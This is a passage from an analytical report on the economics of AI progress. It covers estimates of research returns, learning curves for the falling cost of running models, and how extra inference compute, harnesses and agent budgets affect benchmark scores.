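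The ratio also can't show whether research caused the efficiency gains. If outside work that would have happened anyway produced half of the 0.92, the return to the companies' own research would be 0.53. Efficiency gains may drive hiring as well as compute growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found statistically significant evidence (p = 0.004) that research input affects progress in chess, but called it weak because they couldn't correct for influences of this kind.

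Steady growth can't distinguish a β of 1 from a β of 0.5, because an r of 1 is compatible with either. A change in hiring would be more informative. In the Jones model, the growth rate of g_A is λ·g_R − β·g_A. If research input stopped growing, efficiency growth of 0.92 would fall within a year to 0.48 with a β of 1, but only to 0.63 with a β of 0.5. If efficiency growth didn't slow at all, that would cast doubt on the model's explanation of past progress.

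Experiments could separate the effects of labour and compute more directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve their algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well, perhaps by using AI agents in place of extra people. However, agents may run out of easy improvements sooner than people.

They also suggest the easier option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If compute has a weight of two thirds, and doubling both inputs would double research effort, then doubling researchers alone should add 26% to research effort and doubling compute alone should add 59%. If managers expected much less from either change alone, that would suggest that the inputs are complements and that AI researchers with a fixed supply of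 chips would soon be waiting for experiments.

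## Estimating learning curves for the cost of running AI

AI companies may also gain experience by serving customers. A learning curve for this would plot the cost of a fixed level of performance against the number of tokens served so far. Prices are public. The price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. But prices include profit margins, and the number of tokens served is much harder to find.

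### From price to cost

The analyst picks a benchmark and a score, then finds the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date. The price per token isn't enough for this comparison, because some models use far more tokens than others on the same question. The price of answering a question is

p_in·n_in + p_out·n_out

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes, and p_in and p_out are their prices. If a new model charges half as much per token but uses six times as many tokens, each answer costs three times as much.

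The price can fall because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept lower margins, neither of which makes the software more efficient. In logarithms,

fall in price = fall in hardware cost + fall in margin + gain in efficiency

The analyst would then plot the price, corrected for hardware and margins, against cumulative tokens on log-log axes and calculate the learning rate from the slope.

### Open models at a fixed score

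Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, carried out every step except the last. They collected token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, always taking the cheapest provider, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. Their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from April 2024 to November 2025. The regression is

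ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁·ln(p/(1−p)) + β₂·t

where cost is the price of running the whole benchmark, p is the score and t is time in years. The cost of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Among the remaining models, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues then restricted the estimate to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. Among these models, the cost fell 4.6-fold a year. They assumed that hardware gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing that out leaves an algorithmic gain of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

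On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 70% of the 5.3-fold fall and hardware for 21%. The remaining 9% is the difference between how much prices fell for all models and for open ones, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition. That share is uncertain, because the same calculation gives 37% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where prices fell 11.7-fold for all models but only 4.7-fold for open ones.

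The interval is probably too narrow, because its 35 observations include repeated prices for the same models and it ignores uncertainty in the hardware figure. Excluding beaten models matters even more. With all 72 open-weight observations, the hardware-adjusted factor is 0.85, meaning the cost of a given score rose by about 18% a year, though the interval is also consistent with no change. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities that the benchmark doesn't test.

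Excluding beaten models makes sense for a buyer who always chooses the cheapest option. But it leaves a sample of unusually efficient models, as in the catch-up estimates, whereas Wright's curve covered every plane from one plant.

This uncertainty also affects the estimated returns to research, r. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth gives half the weight to 1.17, the natural logarithm of 3.22. Replacing 1.17 with the logarithm of either end of the interval would change his r from 1.07 to 0.64 or 1.50.

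The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell, but the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The best models got larger and generated more text before answering. If the same work becomes ten times cheaper but the next record takes 100 times as much work, that record costs ten times as much as the last one.

### Why Epoch AI's figures are higher

Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. This 313-fold fall over 21 months is equivalent to 27-fold a year. A line fitted through all six record-setting models gives a fall of 40-fold a year.

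The fastest estimated price declines come from short periods. Epoch AI's data include four models that reached GPT-4o's score on the same test, with prices falling from $7.50 to $0.12 within seven months. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives a nearly 900-fold decline. The first three models alone imply a decline of only about 29-fold a year, so most of the estimate depends on the fourth, Phi 4.

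Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimates. They count the tokens each model uses, which raises the measured cost of recent reasoning models. Their data start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually rapid early fall. They also have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Both studies find faster declines at higher levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

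Counting tokens explains only part of the gap. Luke Emberson and David Roodman counted them in a 2026 report for Epoch AI, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, and still found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks. In one of their examples, cited in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 reached 81% on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later another OpenAI model reached the same score at $0.0004.

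The cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 66% per quarter when a model first reached it, but by only 32% per quarter two years later. Those rates correspond to 75-fold and 4.7-fold declines per year, so an estimate depends heavily on how recently the chosen score was first reached. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing the idea, that the first seller can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Wright's law could produce a similar slowdown, because cumulative output at a new level of performance starts near zero and doubles quickly at first.

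### Price per token and price per task

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how prices changed across all the models on sale, because few customers switch to the cheapest model every month. Zhu combined 64 benchmarks into one capability score and regressed the logarithm of each model's price per token on its score and the month. The month effects show how the price of a given level of capability changed.

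From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or 40%. Tracking each model's own price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, gives a fall of only 0.07 a year, or 7%. Most of the improvement came from new models that were better than the old ones but cost about the same.

Even the 40% figure depends on the capability scale. Zhu found signs that six older benchmarks might have leaked into models' training data. Removing those benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the yearly rate by 0.40 to 0.51 under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third, the change was smaller and its interval included zero.

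*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier instead of capability. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. Performance within a tier rises over time, and this year's economy model may be better than last year's flagship, so these rates understate the fall in quality-adjusted prices.

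Customers care about the total price of a task, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. The first version of Zhu's paper reported that the price per task had risen by 0.47 a year while the price per token fell by 0.51, based on regressions over seven-month windows. With 13-month windows, the price per task fell faster than the price per token.

Zhu has since withdrawn the result. In the revised version, the estimated price per task more than doubles each year with the seven-month window (a natural-log change of 0.79) and falls by 38% a year with the 13-month window (a change of −0.48), but both intervals include zero. The two series also cover different periods, because a longer window needs more data before it gives its first result. The seven-month series starts in September 2025 and the 13-month series in March 2026.

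Better token counts might settle the question. Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied those counts to earlier months, so they can't show whether a model used fewer tokens over time. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's lowest prices, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

### The missing count of tokens

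No public data on cumulative tokens served appear good enough to estimate an experience curve. Epoch AI's "Is a compute crunch coming?" (May 2026) estimates trends in global inference capacity and finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. But neither demand nor capacity measures how many tokens companies have served. An experience curve would also need the total served before the study began, preferably separated by company and level of performance.

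The table shows how much the estimated learning rate depends on the growth of cumulative tokens. The figure for that growth is missing, so the table uses three assumed rates. Each learning rate is 1 − 2^(−m/g), where m is the yearly fall in price and g is the yearly growth of cumulative tokens, both in logarithms.

| Price series | Yearly fall | Learning rate if tokens grow 3-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
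|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, price per token | 1.7-fold | 28% | 14% | 10% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models, hardware-adjusted | 3.2-fold | 52% | 30% | 21% |
| Emberson and Roodman, cost per question | 13-fold | 80% | 54% | 41% |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score | 40-fold | 90% | 67% | 53% |

None of these rates shows that experience caused the fall. By Sahal's argument, any two steady trends would produce one.

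Informal estimates often leave out the token count. If prices fell from $20 to $1 per million tokens in two years, someone might calculate a fall of 78% a year and call that the learning rate. This is correct only if cumulative tokens doubled each year. If they grew tenfold each year, the learning rate would be 37%. Comparisons between technologies have the same problem. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall for AI is far faster than the 1.16-fold they give for lithium-ion batteries, but AI's cumulative output may also have grown much faster.

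Another shortcut is to estimate tokens by dividing a company's revenue by its price per token. If revenue grows at a rate ρ and the price falls at a rate m, estimated tokens grow at ρ + m, and the exponent is

b = m/(m + ρ)

As long as revenue and estimated tokens grow steadily at these rates, b must lie between 0 and 1 and the learning rate below 50%, even if no learning occurs. Estimating tokens from chip capacity has a similar flaw, because the analyst must assume how many tokens a chip can produce, which is part of the efficiency gain being studied.

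Even an exact count would mix tokens that differ greatly in price and computation. In the coding tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), 90% of the tokens at the lowest reasoning setting were cached input, text the system had already processed and stored. Output was less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the spending. At the list prices the paper used, an output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. A company could therefore serve many more tokens by rereading long histories without doing much more computation. Separate counts of fresh input, cached input and output would be more useful than a single total.

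### Savings that don't come from serving

A developer can make a model cheaper to run before it has any customers. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Distillation requires a good larger model and more training compute, but no experience of serving the small model. Gundlach and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why costs fell fastest at high levels of performance.

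Training a small model for longer can have a similar effect. In April 2024, Meta's Llama 2 7B cost $0.13 per million tokens and scored 45% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Three months later, Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.10 and scored 71%. The models are nearly the same size, but Meta trained the newer one on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Better data also helped, but part of the saving on inference came from spending more on training.

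Expected sales affect how much a developer spends on training to reduce running costs. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run, while a smaller model with the same score costs $20 million to train and 50 cents per million tokens to run. The smaller model is cheaper overall once customers use more than 20 trillion tokens. A developer that expects more usage than that will build the smaller model, so high usage and low running costs will go together even if the developer learns nothing from serving customers.

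Competition can lower prices without lowering costs. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* reports that in 2024 the price of DeepSeek V2 soon fell 46% from its release price. Because this was the same model, a better training method can't explain the cut. DeepSeek may have learned to serve it more cheaply, or it may have accepted a lower margin, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

Subsidies can make the price curve flatter or steeper than the cost curve. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025) compares the marketing of AI to a drug dealer's free first dose, with low prices to attract users and higher ones later. If a company sells a service for 50 cents when it costs a dollar to provide, and still charges 50 cents after the cost has halved, its price curve is flat. If the subsidy grows, the price falls faster than the cost. A subsidy that stays a constant percentage of the cost doesn't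 affect the slope.

### Economies of scale in serving

Some savings depend on how many requests arrive at once. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, but it can read them once for a whole batch of requests. Suppose the reading takes 20 milliseconds and each request adds 0.2 milliseconds. Each token then takes 20.2 milliseconds of chip time if the chip handles one request at a time, but 0.4 milliseconds in a batch of 100. Increasing the batch to 1,000 lowers this to 0.22 milliseconds, so most of the saving comes from the first 100 requests.

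Utilisation, the share of time that chips are busy, also affects the cost per token. If a chip costs $2 an hour and can produce 1,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $2.78 when it is busy 20% of the time and $0.69 when it is busy 80% of the time. Both savings are economies of scale, because they disappear if customers leave. In a growing market, they would be as hard to separate from learning in a regression as economies of scale were for factories.

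If the cost of a token includes training, that part of the cost falls as customers use more tokens. This is another economy of scale, like spreading set-up time over more units in Wright's factory. A $100 million training run adds $10 per million tokens if customers use 10 trillion tokens, but only $1 if they use 100 trillion. The effect can be large for the newest models, because the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

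### Following one model on one kind of chip

The cleanest test of learning by serving would follow a single model after its release, since distillation and longer training can't affect a finished model. The closest public evidence is Zhu's estimate that prices for continuing models fall 7% a year, which gives little sign of rapid learning. But developers rarely change the posted price of an existing model, so they could be learning quickly and keeping the savings as profit.

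Companies that host open-weight models could provide better evidence. Like the Liberty shipyards, many of them offer the same product but started at different times and produce different amounts. Each would need to record its cost per token, type of chip, batch size, utilisation and cumulative tokens. The analyst could then check whether hosts with more experience had lower costs at the same level of traffic. Hosts that use the same open-source serving software may learn from each other, so the analyst should also test the industry's cumulative tokens as a measure of experience.

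The months when customers move to a newer model would be especially useful, because traffic to the older model falls while its cumulative count keeps rising. If cost per token rises as batches shrink, economies of scale were important, but if it stays low, learning is a better explanation, unless the host has moved its remaining customers onto fewer chips. Gundlach and colleagues found some price increases for older models, which they attribute mainly to cheap hosts dropping those models, and excluded the increases from their analysis. A study of learning by serving should include them and find out what happened to each host's traffic and costs.

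## Estimating what more inference compute buys

A customer can often get better answers from the same finished model by using more compute on each task, whereas learning to serve the model cheaply doesn't change the quality of its answers. With more compute, a reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought before it answers, and an agent, which takes actions and reads the results, can work for more steps. The customer can also run the model many times and keep the best result, or use search, in which the model proposes several next steps and continues from the most promising one.

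### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1−p)^k

With p at 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance and fifty give 92%.

The formula counts a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere among the k attempts, but a user who can't recognise the correct one and picks at random still has a 5% chance. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. With a checker that accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is correct with probability

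p/(p + (1−p)·f)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct and the checker accepts every correct answer, an accepted answer has a 34% chance of being correct when the checker passes one wrong answer in ten, and an 84% chance when it passes one in a hundred. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct.

Problems also differ in difficulty, so using the average p overstates what repeated attempts can achieve. If p is 10% for half the problems and zero for the rest, the average is 5%, but fifty attempts solve only about 50% of the problems, not the 92% expected if p were 5% for all of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six, with four in common, so together they solved eight. If p were the same for every problem,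 the two runs should have solved about 11 between them, with at most one in common.

### Drawing the curve

An experimenter can measure how additional inference compute affects performance by running every task at each of several budgets, such as $1, $3, $10 and $30 per task, with the same model version and tools. The budgets should grow by a roughly constant factor, and the cost should include failed attempts and choosing between answers.

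The usual graph plots the score against the logarithm of tokens or dollars. A straight line means that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, describes such lines as the middle of an S-curve. He warns that it is hard to distinguish skilful reasoning from brute force by looking at the graph alone.

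When a model solves problems by brute force, making repeated independent attempts that a perfect checker grades, its success rate follows an S-curve against the logarithm of compute. If the problems are equally hard, raising the success rate from 20% to 80% takes 7.2 times as much compute, whatever the chance that a single attempt succeeds. According to *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025), reasoning models often need about 100 times as much for the same rise. This doesn't show that reasoning is worse than brute force, because real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, which flattens the curve, and a longer chain of thought can raise the score without any checker.

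### Sixty-eight open problems

Computers can check formal mathematical proofs almost perfectly. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. The models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

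A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various agent set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, it settled five.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
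| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Of these 192 attempts, 14 (7.3%) succeeded. If every conjecture had that chance of being settled per attempt, three attempts at each would have settled about 12 of these 61 conjectures. Instead, the successes came from a few conjectures, two of which Astra settled every time. The failures are weaker evidence about any single conjecture, because a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt fails three times in a row 51% of the time.

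The size of each attempt matters as well as the number. If p(b) is the chance of success with a budget of b, the chance with a total budget of B is

1 − (1−p(b))^(B/b)

Every recorded success on conjectures 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300. If, for example, an attempt had no chance of success at $300 and a one-in-three chance at $600, spending $1,200 on two $600 attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one success, while spending it on four $300 attempts would give no chance.

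The benchmark run let Astra exceed its assigned budget because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices. The software charged it at an older model's rates, about half of what Astra turned out to cost, so attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only successes that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of conjecture 1. But the model could see the meter, which showed about $140 left when it had actually spent $300, and it might have worked differently had it known the true figure.

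At a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt, a success costs roughly $10,000 on average. Further spending achieved much less. The benchmark run, which produced the disproof of conjecture 1, must have cost about $37,000 at true prices, since 65 attempts hit the faulty limit. The remaining $180,000 or so settled only two more conjectures, at about $90,000 each. This isn't a clean estimate of diminishing returns, because the set-ups varied and some of the money went on conjectures that Astra had already settled.

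Satisfying the strict checker also uses up part of the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof of another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before formalising it.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. To place those proofs on the same curve as Astra's, an analyst would need to know how many attempts they took and how much they cost.

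### Thinking longer about experiments

Most work has no perfect checker, and a researcher's attempts also require resources other than tokens. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design machine-learning experiments. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate AI agent writes the code in every run. Each run has 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The expert baseline for each of the eight tasks is the best human attempt.

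The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. A multiplier of 2 means the model reaches that score in half the chip time. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so the experimenter can vary inference compute while keeping experiment compute fixed.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The 95% intervals are wide, mainly because results vary so much between tasks, and those for low effort (0.39 to 0.93) and maximum effort (0.69 to 2.33) overlap. More reasoning improved speed much more than final quality. From low to maximum effort, the multiplier rose 2.2-fold, but the final score relative to the expert rose only from 0.92 to 1.11.

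Jaffe and Sherburn also made Opus 5 keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It used the time to predict results, search the literature more widely and decide in advance when to abandon an experiment. On the six tasks in this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at ordinary maximum effort and cost 53% more in total. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

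The extra thinking is more worth buying when experiments are expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn's cost figures imply that it added very roughly $140 per run. A 1.38-fold efficiency gain cuts a 40-hour experiment on one chip to 29 hours, which saves about $27 at their price of $2.50 an hour. The thinking therefore isn't worth its cost at that scale unless time is valuable. If the same amount of thinking could guide an experiment on a thousand chips, it would save about $27,000.

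They also tried repeated runs, keeping the run with the best validation score and measuring it on separate test data. Choosing by test score would have given the model a perfect checker, which a real researcher doesn't have.

### When more steps don't help

Extra compute helps an agent only if it can use that compute to correct its mistakes. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested four models small enough to run on a user's own hardware. The agents had to complete 361 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, working only from screenshots.

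Giving the agents earlier screenshots raised average success from about 18% with none to over 25% with one and 28.6% with four, but success slipped to 27.2% with eight. That drop may be due to chance, but the extra images did use more tokens. Without any history, agents often clicked the same menu item repeatedly because they had no record of having tried it.

Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 barely improved success for most of the models. Fewer runs hit the limit, but more ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task complete. Such an agent has no reliable way to recognise a correct answer, so it can't use the remaining steps.

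Lee and Choi also split the work between a planning model and a second model that carried out the plan. This used more tokens and succeeded less often than a single agent, partly because the planner sometimes produced plans in a format that the second model couldn't read. Generating several plans and choosing between them recovered some of the loss but used many tokens.

These results come from small models and may not apply to the largest ones. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1. How much a longer run helps therefore depends partly on the model and can change from one generation to the next.

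### Comparing two generations at the same budget

A new model often scores higher and also uses more compute per task. Let O(b) be the old model's score with budget b, N(b) the new model's, and b_O and b_N the budgets they actually used. The gain splits into

N(b_N) − O(b_O) = [N(b_O) − O(b_O)] + [N(b_N) − N(b_O)]

The first bracket is the improvement at the old budget. The second is what the new model gains from the larger budget.

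In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord applied this method to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. He assumed that Anthropic built it by adding reinforcement learning to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he measured the budget in output tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
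|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

An earlier Epoch AI analysis attributed only about half the gain to longer reasoning. It switched off the new model's reasoning, then compared that model with the old one. But Ord notes that even then, the new model wrote about twice as many tokens as the old one, so part of the gain attributed to training came from using more inference compute.

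The split between training and extra tokens also depends on the token budget at which the models are compared, just as the value of a scale-dependent method depends on training compute. Ord compares the models at the small budget. If the old model would have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, comparing them at the large budget would attribute all 34 points on MATH Level 5 to the new training. The 28 points that Ord attributes to extra tokens require both the training and the tokens. His 82% is best read as the share of the gain that customers must pay for every time they use the model.

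A fair comparison should also use the larger budget in whatever way most improves the old model's score. The old model may not be able to reason for longer, but it could make 30 attempts, with the final answer chosen by vote. In TasteVal, the scores of Opus 5 with extra thinking and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 were statistically indistinguishable, but Opus 5 cost 42% more. This compares the models at equal scores instead of equal budgets, and it suggests that a customer could have had much of the newer model's advantage earlier by paying more.

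### Ord and Epoch AI on how long the cost lasts

Ord argues that AI progress will depend increasingly on inference spending because reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

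Reinforcement learning was still good value at first because developers used so little of it. A tenfold increase that takes total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount raises the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimated in October 2025 that leading developers were close to that point. Further gains would then have to come mostly from inference, and developers can't spread its cost over many users as they can with training.

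Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that adding compute to inference often works better than adding it to reinforcement learning. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and there were few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study at much smaller scales, an improved method more than doubled it.

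Epoch AI's other objection rests on the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. It estimates the fall here at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. An OpenAI model from April 2025 needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and one from December 2025 needed about 5 million. Because the newer model's price per token was higher, the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained on the output of larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

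In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord focuses on the cost of the best performance available at a given time. Using a METR graph of time horizons against spending, he divides the cost of completing a task by the hours a human would need for it. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per human hour on two-hour tasks, and the latter rate is the same as a human engineer's. The totals were about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, so a 25-fold increase in spending made the horizon 2.7 times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. But Ord had only a few models, and he suspects that METR's estimated prices for the OpenAI ones were too high.

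*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that progress should count as bought with inference spending only if the model's cost rises as a percentage of the human cost for the same task. A task that takes a human twice as long will naturally take a model more tokens. If the model's cost stays at, say, 10% of the human cost, longer tasks don't make AI less competitive, even though each one costs more. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't involve a rise in that percentage, but the paper's graphs use invented data.

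Gundlach and colleagues found that costs are falling for a fixed score but rising for the best models, so Ord and Epoch AI can both be right. If a task first becomes possible at ten times the human cost, and that cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, AI will match the human price in 12 to 17 months. If the tasks that become possible each year start at twice the previous year's multiple of human cost, the wait for AI to match the human price will grow by four or five months every year. The evidence for falling costs is stronger than the evidence for rising starting multiples, because it comes from several datasets. Testing whether the starting multiples are rising would require plotting each model's cost per human hour, at true prices, against its release date.

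### One model in two harnesses

These comparisons also depend on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published the score and total cost at every level of reasoning effort.

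| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, probably because a model that thinks more before each move wastes fewer moves. A graph of score against dollars would make it look as if spending less improved performance in the Standard harness. The effort setting is a poor substitute for a budget, so an experimenter should measure what each run used.

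The harness also affects how much extra reasoning appears to help. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, where the score was already near its ceiling. On games the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model probably used some of its compute to rediscover what it had already worked out.

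Comparing models run in different harnesses can exaggerate progress between generations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra leads by 55 points. The other 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain came from giving Astra a different harness.

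Similar features also helped the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retained reasoning and compaction tripled its score. If Sol's 7.8% also tripled, it would have reached about 23%, and the gap between the two models would be 77 points with these features and 55 without them. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, because all their models get the same tools, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer can buy. To measure progress between generations, an analyst needs both models' scores in the same harness, and preferably in both.

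## Measuring resource use that the agent chooses

Scores directly show the effect of a larger budget only when the experimenter assigns the budget, because an agent that chooses its own budget may use the most resources on the tasks it is most likely to fail.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, recognises the hard ones and spends more on them.

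| Task | Success rate with $1 | Success rate with $10 | What the agent spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | $1 |
| Hard | 10% | 30% | $10 |

In the logs, the agent succeeds on 80% of its $1 tasks and 30% of its $10 tasks, so spending ten times as much seems to lower success by 50 points. Yet more money helps with both kinds of task. Spending $1 on everything would give an average success rate of 45%, and spending $10 on everything would give 62.5%. The gap in the logs is

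30 − 80 = (30 − 10) + (10 − 80)

The first bracket is the true effect of spending on the hard tasks, a gain of 20 points. The second is selection bias. Even if the agent had spent $1 on every task, it would have scored 70 points lower on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

In real logs, agents sometimes spend the most on tasks they fail. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents six AI development tasks, four of them with the same 12-hour limit. Ten of the agents spent the most on one of these four, building software to serve a large language model. Six of the 11 scored zero on it, while there were only two failures across the other five tasks. This is most likely because the task was harder, not because spending more made the agents fail.

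Comparing runs of a single task doesn't remove the problem, because an agent's spending also depends on how the run goes. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time, and the agent stops at its first success or after five attempts. Every run that costs less than $5 succeeds, but only 20% of the $5 runs do. Even so, allowing five attempts instead of one raises the success rate from 20% to 67%.

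The bias can also go the other way if an agent quickly abandons hopeless tasks and persists with promising ones, which makes resource use look more productive than it is. An analyst can adjust for task difficulty, for example by using the time a skilled human needs. But that leaves out whatever the agent runs into during the task, such as an obscure bug that makes it use more resources and lowers its chance of success.

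### Letting chance set the budget

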